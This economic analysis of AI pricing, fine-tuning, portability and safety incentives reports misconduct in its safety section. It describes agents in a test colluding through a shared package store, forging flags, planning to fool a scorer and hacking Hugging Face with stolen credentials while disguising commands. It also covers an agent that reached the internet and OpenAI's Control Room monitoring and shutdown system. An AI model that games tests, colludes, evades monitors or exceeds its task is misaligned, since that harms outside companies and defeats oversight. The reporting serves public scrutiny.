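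Cheaper prompts strengthen OpenAI's explanation in a way the formula leaves out, because companies used to tune models partly to avoid sending long instructions with every request. OpenAI gives the example of Indeed, a job-search company that tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and shortened its prompts by 80 per cent. This helped Indeed increase its messages to job seekers from under a million a month to about 20 million. If the figures apply to all those messages, OpenAI processed at least four times as many prompt tokens for Indeed as before, so even a seller that charged by the token could gain from shorter prompts.

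Caching now provides much of that saving without any training. If a company sent the same 5,000 tokens of instructions with a million requests, the instructions would cost $40,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, or $2,000 from the cache. Tuning that made them 80 per cent shorter would save $32,000 without caching and $1,600 with it, before the cost of training and testing.

Fine-tuning was also difficult. Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the modern method, said in 2023 that he still didn't know how to fine-tune language models properly, according to Sawers. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, argues that fine-tuning works but takes too much money and time for both sellers and users. Sawers's article appeared on the blog of Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing what agents know without retraining them, so it may favour the view that fine-tuning is finished.

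Falling need and the cost of running the platform probably worked together, since the cost per customer rose as fewer customers used it. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by publishing how many customers were still training models in early 2026.

### Who still trains models for customers

In May, according to Sawers, Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that better models haven't removed the need for fine-tuning everywhere. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all large cloud companies. A cloud company earns money when a customer trains a model and again when the customer runs it, and a customer who has trained a model there has a reason to stay. That may explain why these companies kept a service that OpenAI dropped, but there are too few cases to be sure.

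Other firms train open-weight models, whose owners can't withdraw copies that customers have already downloaded. In October 2025, the start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on customers' data and lets customers download the trained model. They can take it to any host, so Thinking Machines has to rely more on the quality and price of its service to keep them.

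Few products keep updating their weights as people use them. According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, has written about a small elite of companies that continually train on the use of their own products. Voss named Cursor, a code editor, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent. These companies have specialist staff and their own clusters of chips. This training presumably pools the work of many users, so it improves the product for everyone without giving any one customer its own model. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the winning firm earns more from this kind of learning.

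Everyone else, in Voss's account, now improves what surrounds the model, such as its prompts, tools and tests. An agent can still learn from a customer this way, by keeping notes on what worked and reading them before the next task. These notes may be easier to move than a tuned model, because another model can read them, but that depends on where they are stored. A company that keeps them among its own files can give them to a rival seller's agent right away, while one that leaves them in the seller's memory store needs the seller to provide a way to export them.

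### Moving a memory

People can already move much of what a chat assistant has stored about them by asking it to write this out and pasting the answer into another assistant. In 2025, Anthropic added a feature to Claude for importing memories this way, along with a way to export them. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations. A newcomer gains more from importing memories than an established seller does, because it can attract more new users and has fewer existing ones who might leave.

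When the assistant writes a summary, it may omit details it uses only occasionally, and the seller may also hold data that never appears in the memory, such as estimates of which kinds of answer a person prefers. Some laws give people a right to move the data they have provided, such as their purchases, but not what a firm has derived from it, such as recommendations. *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* shows that this partial right can make switching harder, because people who expect to be able to leave may share more in the meantime.

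For example, suppose what an assistant has learned would cost $120 to replace, and a new law lets its user take half of it when they switch. If the user shares no more than before, the switching cost falls to $60. But if the user feels safer and shares three times as much, the learning would cost $360 to replace, and the law raises the switching cost from $120 to $180, the cost of replacing the half left behind. The user has presumably gained a more helpful assistant, so they are not necessarily worse off.

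The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a broader right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Customers are entitled to the data they put in and the data their use generates, but not to material that would reveal the provider's trade secrets.

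The Act probably covers hosted AI models, since it defines cloud services broadly. It also seems clearly to cover prompts, answers and uploaded training examples. Its coverage of tuned weights is less certain, because a provider could argue that releasing them would reveal something about its own model. Even if customers obtained the small correction file that LoRA produces, they would still need the original model to use it. The Act therefore mainly reduces t, the cost of moving, and helps customers take their raw data, but it does less to help them take what a seller has derived from that data.

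Such rules also affect what sellers offer new users. A seller that can no longer expect to earn $120 from a locked-in user has no reason to give away $120 to attract one. Hagiu and Wright find a similar effect when a law forces firms to share data with rivals. Customers usually gain when the weaker firm learns more, but firms that expect the law may compete less aggressively beforehand, so customers can lose overall. Users who would have switched often are the most likely to gain from easier switching, while those who would never have left lose their free months unless the later surcharge also disappears.

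### Companies that hold the weights themselves

Some American companies avoid depending on a seller's memory or tuning service by adapting open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. An investigation of this practice, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, found that firms "from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies" were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. The committees examined Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

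Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and Airbnb has fine-tuned another model to summarise support cases. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted chief executive Brian Chesky's public description of Qwen as "fast and cheap".

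Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. The developers therefore earned nothing directly from this use, while the firms that supplied the computers earned money from it. By the profit test, a developer would need another source of income to justify building such a model. The House committees point to state investment funds and subsidised computing, which have helped leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

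In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that these models were still far from the norm at large companies outside a few niches, including highly regulated industries, though several executives were experimenting with them. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear said the models were attractive for their cost and speed, and because using them avoids the risk that an AI lab might create a competing product. The House committees describe the models as already widely used, but say much of that use is hard to track. A company may not know which model is inside a product it has bought.

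The committees predict the pattern Klemperer described, in which a product is cheap to adopt but becomes expensive once customers depend on it. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone networks bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. New licences for some Chinese models already require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. China has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

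A developer has less room to raise its price when customers hold the model's weights. A seller that hosts a model can change its terms or shut the model down, but a company with its own copy can keep using the old version, normally under the licence that came with it. If Alibaba began charging for the next version of Qwen, Airbnb could keep its tuned model and pay only if the improvement was worth the price. Alibaba would then be like a firm selling upgrades to people who already own a lasting copy.

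Airbnb would still have a lot of work to do if it wanted to leave Qwen altogether. The House committees estimate that replacing an adapted model can take months, because companies build other products around it and may lose track of where they use it. The original training examples, a set of tests and good records of where the model is used would shorten the work, and a company can keep all three for itself, whichever model it uses.

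## Does pricing steer development, or follow it?

Alibaba keeps building new versions of Qwen even though Airbnb pays it nothing to use them. So user payments can't be the only thing that determines which AI capabilities a firm develops. Pricing could also follow development, if firms build whatever their engineers can make work and then change their prices to fit.

### Research that follows expected profit

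The idea that prices direct invention goes back at least to John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that firms look for labour-saving inventions when labour becomes expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) extended the idea with a model in which inventors choose which kind of technology to improve. They favour technologies that produce expensive goods, because each sale brings in more, and technologies with many users, because there are more sales. These effects can conflict, since a scarce kind of worker may produce expensive goods but offer only a small market for new tools.

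Suppose a laboratory divides its research budget between coding agents and chat. Spending x on either one brings in

k × π × √x,

where π is the profit from an advance and k measures how productive research in that area is. The laboratory earns the most when the last dollar brings in the same amount in both areas, which means dividing the budget in the ratio

x₁/x₂ = (k₁π₁ / k₂π₂)².

If the two areas start out equal, each gets half the money. When the profit from coding agents doubles, their share rises to four-fifths. It rises by the same amount if profit stays the same and research on agents becomes twice as productive, so someone who sees only the budget can't tell which happened.

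To tell whether pricing steers development or follows it, a researcher needs a change in profit that has nothing to do with the state of the science. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used one from the American drug industry in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs taken by young people shrank and the market for those taken by middle-aged people grew. This shift resulted from births decades earlier, not from advances in chemistry. They worked out how much each age group spent on each category of drug, used population and income figures to predict how each market would change, and compared the predictions with approvals of new drugs between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs in it rose by 4 to 6 per cent.

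That is strong evidence that firms develop what they expect to sell. It is weaker evidence about pricing, because ageing changed the number of customers, not how they paid. No comparable test of AI companies appears in the public record. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, assume that these companies will direct research towards commercial incentives, but don't test this. Still, a firm that responds to expected profit should respond when a new way of charging changes that profit. In the first section's example, a shorter report cost a seller $20 million in revenue if the seller charged by the token and nothing if it charged by the report.

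### Which came first?

GitHub's switch to token billing looks like a case of pricing following capability. GitHub explained the switch by saying that Copilot had already grown from an assistant inside a code editor into a platform for long agent sessions.

A firm can build an agent while planning to change the price later, so the order of events doesn't show whether pricing steered development. GitHub also depends on models from other developers, including Anthropic, which was already charging by the token when it trained its models to work through long coding tasks. Anthropic's pricing may therefore have encouraged the capability that later led GitHub to change its own price.

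GitHub moved monthly subscribers to Copilot's individual plans to token billing on 1 June, but let annual subscribers keep paying by the request until their plans expired. Comparing the two groups could show how much less people use agents when they pay for each token, though imperfectly, because GitHub also made some models use up more of an annual subscriber's requests from the same day. The comparison can't show what GitHub would have built under the old billing, because both groups use the same Copilot.

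IBM's unbundling is the best example of a price change that came before a change in development. IBM began charging for its programs because it feared antitrust suits, not because the programs had changed, and it cut back what it developed only afterward. But this is one company, and the account comes largely from Burton Grad's memory.

Adobe's engineers turned to cloud features after the company launched its subscription in 2012. This is weaker evidence that pricing steers development, because the same executives planned the price and the features together, and faster internet connections made both more attractive. Intercom priced Fin, its AI customer service agent, below what it cost to run, and the cost later fell. But language models were getting cheaper for everyone, so the pricing may not have caused the drop.

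### Where the money comes from

If prices shape development, they should matter most at firms that rely on customers' payments for revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, shows how far this describes Anthropic. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile based partly on the filing and its November amendment, reports that usage charges brought in 79 per cent of revenue and subscriptions 21 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has no advertising business.

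OpenAI's finances are less clear. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent from the previous quarter. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes more than half of it to businesses, but these figures don't separate subscriptions, tokens and advertising. If the $2.5 billion OpenAI projected from ads this year came in evenly, ads would make up about 6 per cent of the third quarter's revenue. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp (2026) puts the operating loss for that quarter at about $10.9 billion.

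| | Anthropic, January to September 2026 | OpenAI, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | about $10 billion |
| Charges for use | $26.3 billion | unknown |
| Subscriptions | $6.9 billion | unknown |
| Advertising | none | unknown |
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion | about $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 96% | 48% |

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all its costs, whereas OpenAI's covers about half. This is new for Anthropic. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, a figure from its prospectus reported in Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Customers covered little more than a third of its costs that year, and investors paid for much of the research behind the models it sells today. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025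 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

Investment lets a laboratory build for the prices it expects in a few years instead of the ones it can charge now, but prices still matter because most investors also want profit. Suppose an always-on agent will lose $100 million this year on a flat fee but should earn $200 million in 2028, once customers pay by use. To an investor who wants a return of 20 per cent a year, $200 million in two years is worth $139 million today. That is more than the $100 million loss, so the agent is worth building, though someone who looked only at this year's prices would expect the firm to drop it.

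Anthropic's founders could also choose to earn less. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Outside shareholders will therefore have little power to make the company pursue its most profitable research, though the founders may well pursue it anyway.

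### Rivals with different revenue and similar aims

Anthropic's latest Opus model seems to be evidence against the view that token pricing encourages long-winded agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that customers pay 40 per cent less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, a seller needs 67 per cent more tasks to collect the same revenue. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

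Competition explains much of this. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work towards whichever has the better model for a task. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 21 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, or roughly $710 million each. Losing one of them would have cost more than the price reductions did. As described in the section on token pricing, a seller gains from cheaper work when customers compare the cost of finished jobs and can leave. Anthropic was responding to its revenue, though not in the direction expected from token pricing alone.

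Rivalry also gives firms with different sources of income a reason to build the same things. Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use, OpenAI sells flat-fee plans to a huge consumer audience and carries ads, and Google earns most of its income from advertising. All three build large general models and coding agents. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it wants Claude to handle increasingly open-ended tasks, eventually with millions of copies working at once. That goal suits a company that charges by the token, but OpenAI has much the same aims.

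The three companies are not independent cases, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and all three firms sell tokens to developers alongside their other products. Even so, if how a firm charges strongly determined its research, their research would probably differ more than it does.

### The laboratory as its own customer

A laboratory can also use its own AI, in which case no customer price applies. Gertz and Kilcrease count this internal use, which has become large, as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments.

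OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. In new figures OpenAI published in November, the median had reached $2,400. Over 20 working days that comes to $48,000, as much as 2,400 ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay in a month. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest figure was $23,000 a day.

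Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Neely (2026), a commentator who draws on the filing, reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the monthly value of this use has exceeded the company's spending on staff, excluding stock, since April. Huamani reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude handles 26 per cent of the company's model research and development.

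List prices can overstate the cost of a laboratory's internal use. Use priced at $2,400 costs the laboratory that much in lost sales if the chips would otherwise serve paying customers, but only electricity and wear if they would otherwise stand idle. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than cloud companies would supply, so its internal use probably displaces some sales. A laboratory that gives up this revenue must expect faster research to be worth more.

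A laboratory's incentives change for all three kinds of system when it builds them for its own use. A flat fee discourages a firm from offering agents that run all night, but a laboratory that wants faster research has no such reason to withhold them from its own staff. It also gains fully from software that fixes itself, because internal repairs don't reduce its income from maintenance contracts. OpenAI says that its agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and that one team that used to help researchers with such problems has stopped holding help sessions. A laboratory also keeps whatever an agent learns about its code, without the risk that a customer will take that knowledge elsewhere.

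An AI company can also use less reliable agents in its own research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A customer who paid by the result would owe nothing for many of the others, but a researcher can correct an agent halfway and still save time.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It set the intermediate goal of a "research intern" in autumn 2025, well before this year's changes to flat-fee plans, so those changes are an unlikely cause. The reasons it gives are human welfare, cheaper advanced AI and help with safety research. But companies tend to describe their motives flatteringly, and there is also a strong commercial reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.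 If that reading is right, building general AI and making money require the same research, and asking executives about their motives won't show which aim is driving it.

### Research, release and promotion

A firm decides what to research, what to release and what to promote, and pricing doesn't bear on these equally.

Pricing seems to have the least influence on the broad direction of research. Laboratories make money from the same general models through subscriptions, per-token fees and advertising, so no single pricing method can explain what those models do. Total expected revenue probably matters a great deal, as do competition and the laboratory's own needs. Pricing more plausibly influences narrower projects, such as caching, shorter reasoning or memory, because their value to the seller depends directly on how customers pay.

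Research can change direction quickly when one path becomes harder to pursue. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing it gave to Astra training and experiments fell by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the freed computing went to other models. Prices played no part in this, but an outsider could use similar weekly records of computing by project, from before and after a price change, to see whether research moved.

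A comparison group would be essential. Suppose a firm switches one product from a flat fee to per-token pricing, and the number of engineers working on long-running agents for it rises from 20 to 35. If the number also rises from 20 to 30 at a similar product that keeps its flat fee, the price change explains only about 5 of the 15 extra engineers. It would be best to study price changes that a court or a new law forces on a firm, for the same reason that IBM's case is useful.

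Pricing affects release more clearly than it affects development. OpenAI kept Dots off its $20 plan until it had cut their running cost, and GitHub could offer long agent sessions under its old billing only by absorbing much of the expense. Risk also affects release. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 widely but restricts Mythos 5.1, which Sacra describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. To measure how much pricing contributes to release decisions, an outsider would need a dated list of capabilities that were ready but held back, with the reason for each delay and the cost per user that managers expected.

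Promotion is the easiest decision to change and probably the one that pricing influences most. A firm can switch on metering by default, raise a usage limit or move an agent to the front page without training anything. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users as it prepares to go public. If so, its default settings, sales bonuses and advertising should shift towards its most profitable products within months. Outsiders can track the defaults and the advertising, but they would need to know the firm's profit on each product to tell whether it was promoting its most profitable products or its most popular ones.

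## What these incentives mean for safety

Pricing influences which AI systems firms release and promote, but a system's profitability does not determine whether it is safe. The risk from a system depends partly on whether anyone can correct its behaviour after the sale, whether anyone can observe what it does, and who pays if it causes harm. These factors vary with the kind of system and whose computers it runs on.

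### Software that changes after the sale

A billing program that repairs itself can keep working after its seller goes bankrupt or drops support. This is safer in one respect, because attackers look for old software that nobody patches. But each repair changes the program, so the customer is no longer running the version it tested. If a repair introduces a fault, the seller may not know which version the customer has, and the customer may not know that anything changed.

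In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that write their own tools and keep them for later tasks. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases, even though nobody was attacking them. When the agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may write safer code.

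Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. Every model scored worse on safety tests afterwards. One agent that operated a computer avoided phishing websites before this training but clicked on them afterwards.

Such changes are hard to undo. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on blocking harmful updates but little evidence that repairs last once a system starts learning again. An agent may copy a bad lesson from its memory into a summary, and from there into a rule it follows every day. Deleting the original memory leaves the rule in place. An attacker needs only one route to succeed, as Chen and colleagues point out, while a repair has to correct every place the lesson has reached.

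A firm that collects a subscription has more reason to pay for that search than one that sold a perpetual licence years ago.

### Stopping a hosted system

A seller that hosts a model can correct it for every customer at once. For example, OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because customers did not hold their own copies.

OpenAI can also stop individual jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring models read the working model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. Control Room then marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from a model, the system checks the job's permission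 and refuses. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all such requests until the service recovers.

The 35-second figure doesn't cover customers' jobs. OpenAI says its customer service runs on a more centralised system, which it can already take offline. The figure also excludes the time needed to notice a problem. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. A fast shutdown helps little if nobody decides to use it, and it can't recall data that an agent has already sent.

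Monitoring AI for problems is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI says this cost comes from internal research and that customers will not pay for it. If a seller monitored customers' agents as closely, the always-on user in the earlier $20 plan would cost it $240 a month instead of $200. A seller charging a flat fee would have to absorb the extra $40. A seller charging by the token could raise its price, but would risk losing customers to a rival that monitored less.

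Central control also makes customers depend on one firm. A faulty update or an outage affects all of them at once. They can also lose a version they have tested. Suppose a hospital takes three months to check that a model summarises patients' notes correctly, and the seller retires the model a year after releasing it. The hospital gets nine months of use at most. If it starts testing the replacement only when it receives 60 days' notice, the old model will disappear a month before the tests are finished. The new model may be safer overall and still make mistakes on cases the old one handled well.

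### What a system learns from one customer

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if the customer means no harm. Training on a narrow task changes some of the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests. A customer who chooses the training examples can include some that reinforce those refusals. Shao and colleagues note that this is harder when a system chooses its own training examples.

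Stored memory can have a similar effect without changing any weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. With access to those strategies, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

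An agent with memory can also learn to please people in ways that harm them or the business. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback, then retrieves them when a similar request arrives. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent learns that refunds lead to good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. In 40 test cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models of 2025 took, more than 60 per cent of the time, actions that had worked before but hurt the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences for these cases themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often real agents would go wrong.

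Outcome-based pricing could make the refund problem worse. Under Salesforce's rules, explicitly positive feedback makes a conversation billable. If an agent gave an unnecessary $30 refund and the customer responded with explicitly positive feedback, the shop would lose $30 and owe Salesforce $2. Salesforce would have no immediate financial reason to correct the agent's behavior.

The shop would, which is part of the case for letting customers control what their systems learn. Customers often know best what a mistake looks like in their own work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this into a model of safety training. If the seller trains a model on n safety examples and a customer adds k of its own, the customer gets the benefit of

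k + n^ρ

examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the seller's examples fit the customer's work less well. If ρ is ½, 10,000 examples from the seller are worth only 100 of the customer's own. But the seller's examples help everyone. With 200 customers, they do as much good as 20,000 examples that the customers would otherwise have to collect separately. The model therefore supports some safety work by customers, but it would be wasteful to leave all of it to them.

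Customers who hold a model's weights can keep a tested version, run their own checks and restore an earlier copy if training goes wrong. But they lose the seller's monitoring, and a small company may have nobody who would notice if its model stopped refusing dangerous requests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Customers can partly protect themselves by testing a system or cancelling a contract, but other people can't. Open-ended systems are the most likely to affect these other people because the customer doesn't choose each step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did.

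OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through a specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

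Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. However, they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so they started large joint projects to fool it, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the forged flags would have passed. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

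No customer had ordered the work behind the attack, and OpenAI earned no fee for the tokens or the results, so no pricing model directly rewarded what the agents did. Competition may help explain why OpenAI builds such persistent agents, but METR's account doesn't establish that. It shows how a test score can lead agents to harm a company that had no part in the test. An agent sold by the result must also meet a measure of success, and a customer's contract would give Hugging Face no say in how the agent met it.

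The agents were also hard to observe. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands, though only on a small scale. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, so many that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

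According to The Decoder, METR has said that a deeper investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months. Ordinary customers couldn't attempt one because sellers don't give them access to training records.

### Why the market may supply too little safety

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that a firm that charges everyone the same price sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one closest to leaving. The price doesn't reflect how much quality is worth to everyone else. This problem arises even when buyers know exactly what they are getting.

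Suppose a seller has 100 customers and could make its agent safer for $3,000 a year. The improvement is worth $20 to the customer closest to leaving and $50 to the average customer. The seller can raise its price by only $20 without losing anyone. That would bring in $2,000, so the seller doesn't make the improvement, even though it would be worth $5,000 to customers in total. If the customer closest to leaving cared more about safety than the average customer did, the seller might spend too much on it.

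Charging different prices can solve this problem. If 40 of the customers value the improvement at $95 and the other 60 at $20, the seller can offer it as a $90 extra and collect $3,600. This works well for safeguards that protect the buyer but badly for those that protect outsiders, because the customers who decline to pay may be the ones whose agents do the damage.

Buyers often can't tell how safe a system is, which reduces what they will pay for safety. A customer who values a working safeguard at $50, but thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it works, will pay about $12.50. A seller whose safeguard does work can't charge more unless the seller can prove that the safeguard works.

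The price doesn't include harm to outsiders, the H in the social test. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and lowers by 5 percentage points the chance of a hack that would do $50 million of damage to another company. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, but neither the seller nor its customers would gain from it unless they had to pay for the damage.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a firm pays for safety research up front while much of the benefit goes to its competitors, so firms expect a lower return on it than on other investments.

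### Business customers and insurers

Some buyers have good reason to demand safety. In Tsoy's model, several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, use one seller's language model to serve their customers. If the language model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled trip, the agency loses money or reputation. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer language model, which gives the seller a reason to invest in safety even if it bears none of the losses from accidents.

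The seller may still invest too little because it has to bargain over the gains. Suppose $600,000 of safety training would save ten agencies $100,000 each. If the seller can get only half of the savings in higher fees, it would collect $500,000, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates separately.

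Tsoy finds that the seller invests more in safety if it charges running costs plus a fixed fee than if it makes its profit on each token. A higher price per token makes each booking more expensive for an agency, so agencies sell less and there is less profit to share. With five agencies selling moderately similar trips (½ on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and ρ = ½, the seller trains on 36 per cent more safety examples under the fixed fee.

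But that figure applies when the agencies also do safety training. In the model, they then cut back their training by just enough to cancel the seller's extra effort, so their chatbots end up no safer. The fixed fee makes the chatbots safer only if the seller is already doing all the safety training. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model doesn't show how either fee would affect an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

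Insurers could create demand too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that insurers might build models of the risks, enforce safety codes and fund research. An insurer that covered several AI companies would recover more of the benefit of research than any one of them would. If a $10 million project reduced expected claims by $4 million at each of four companies, a single company would lose $6 million by paying for it, whereas an insurer of all four would gain $6 million. The insurer would gain only if the companies faced claims, and only until competition forced it to lower its premiums.

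There is little public evidence of how much business customers or insurers will pay for safer AI. OpenAI's spending on monitoring shows that a firm may pay for safety without charging customers for it. The company also told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports since the Hugging Face incident. It could have done so to reassure business customers, to prepare for lawsuits or because its staff were alarmed, and the public record doesn't show which of these motives mattered.

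### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are a public nuisance, and that the company misled people about safety. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

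Bonta also blames a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents (quoted in The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

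No court has ruled on California's claims. A public-nuisance claim could be important for open-ended systems because it doesn't depend on a contract between OpenAI and the people at risk. The demand for OpenAI's profits may be harder to apply because the agents were taking a test that earned no revenue. The court would have to decide which later profits came from testing them unsafely.

Florida's earlier case concerns ChatGPT, a product already on sale. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming negligence and strict liability, under which a seller can owe damages even if it was careful. It seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users before California filed its case. If these suits succeed, they would make sellers pay more of the cost of harm to users,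 while California's would extend that financial pressure to what happens inside a laboratory.

### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | What it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller loses money when its system harms people | Harm that nobody traces to the seller, or that exceeds what it can pay |
| Token audits | The seller gains less by overstating use | Harmful or unnecessary work that it counts correctly |
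| Portability rules | The seller has to keep customers by serving them well | Harm to people who aren't customers |
| Spending caps | The seller earns nothing from work beyond the cap | Harmful actions that cost little |
| Retirement commitments | The seller can't save money by withdrawing a model early | Faults in the model it keeps |

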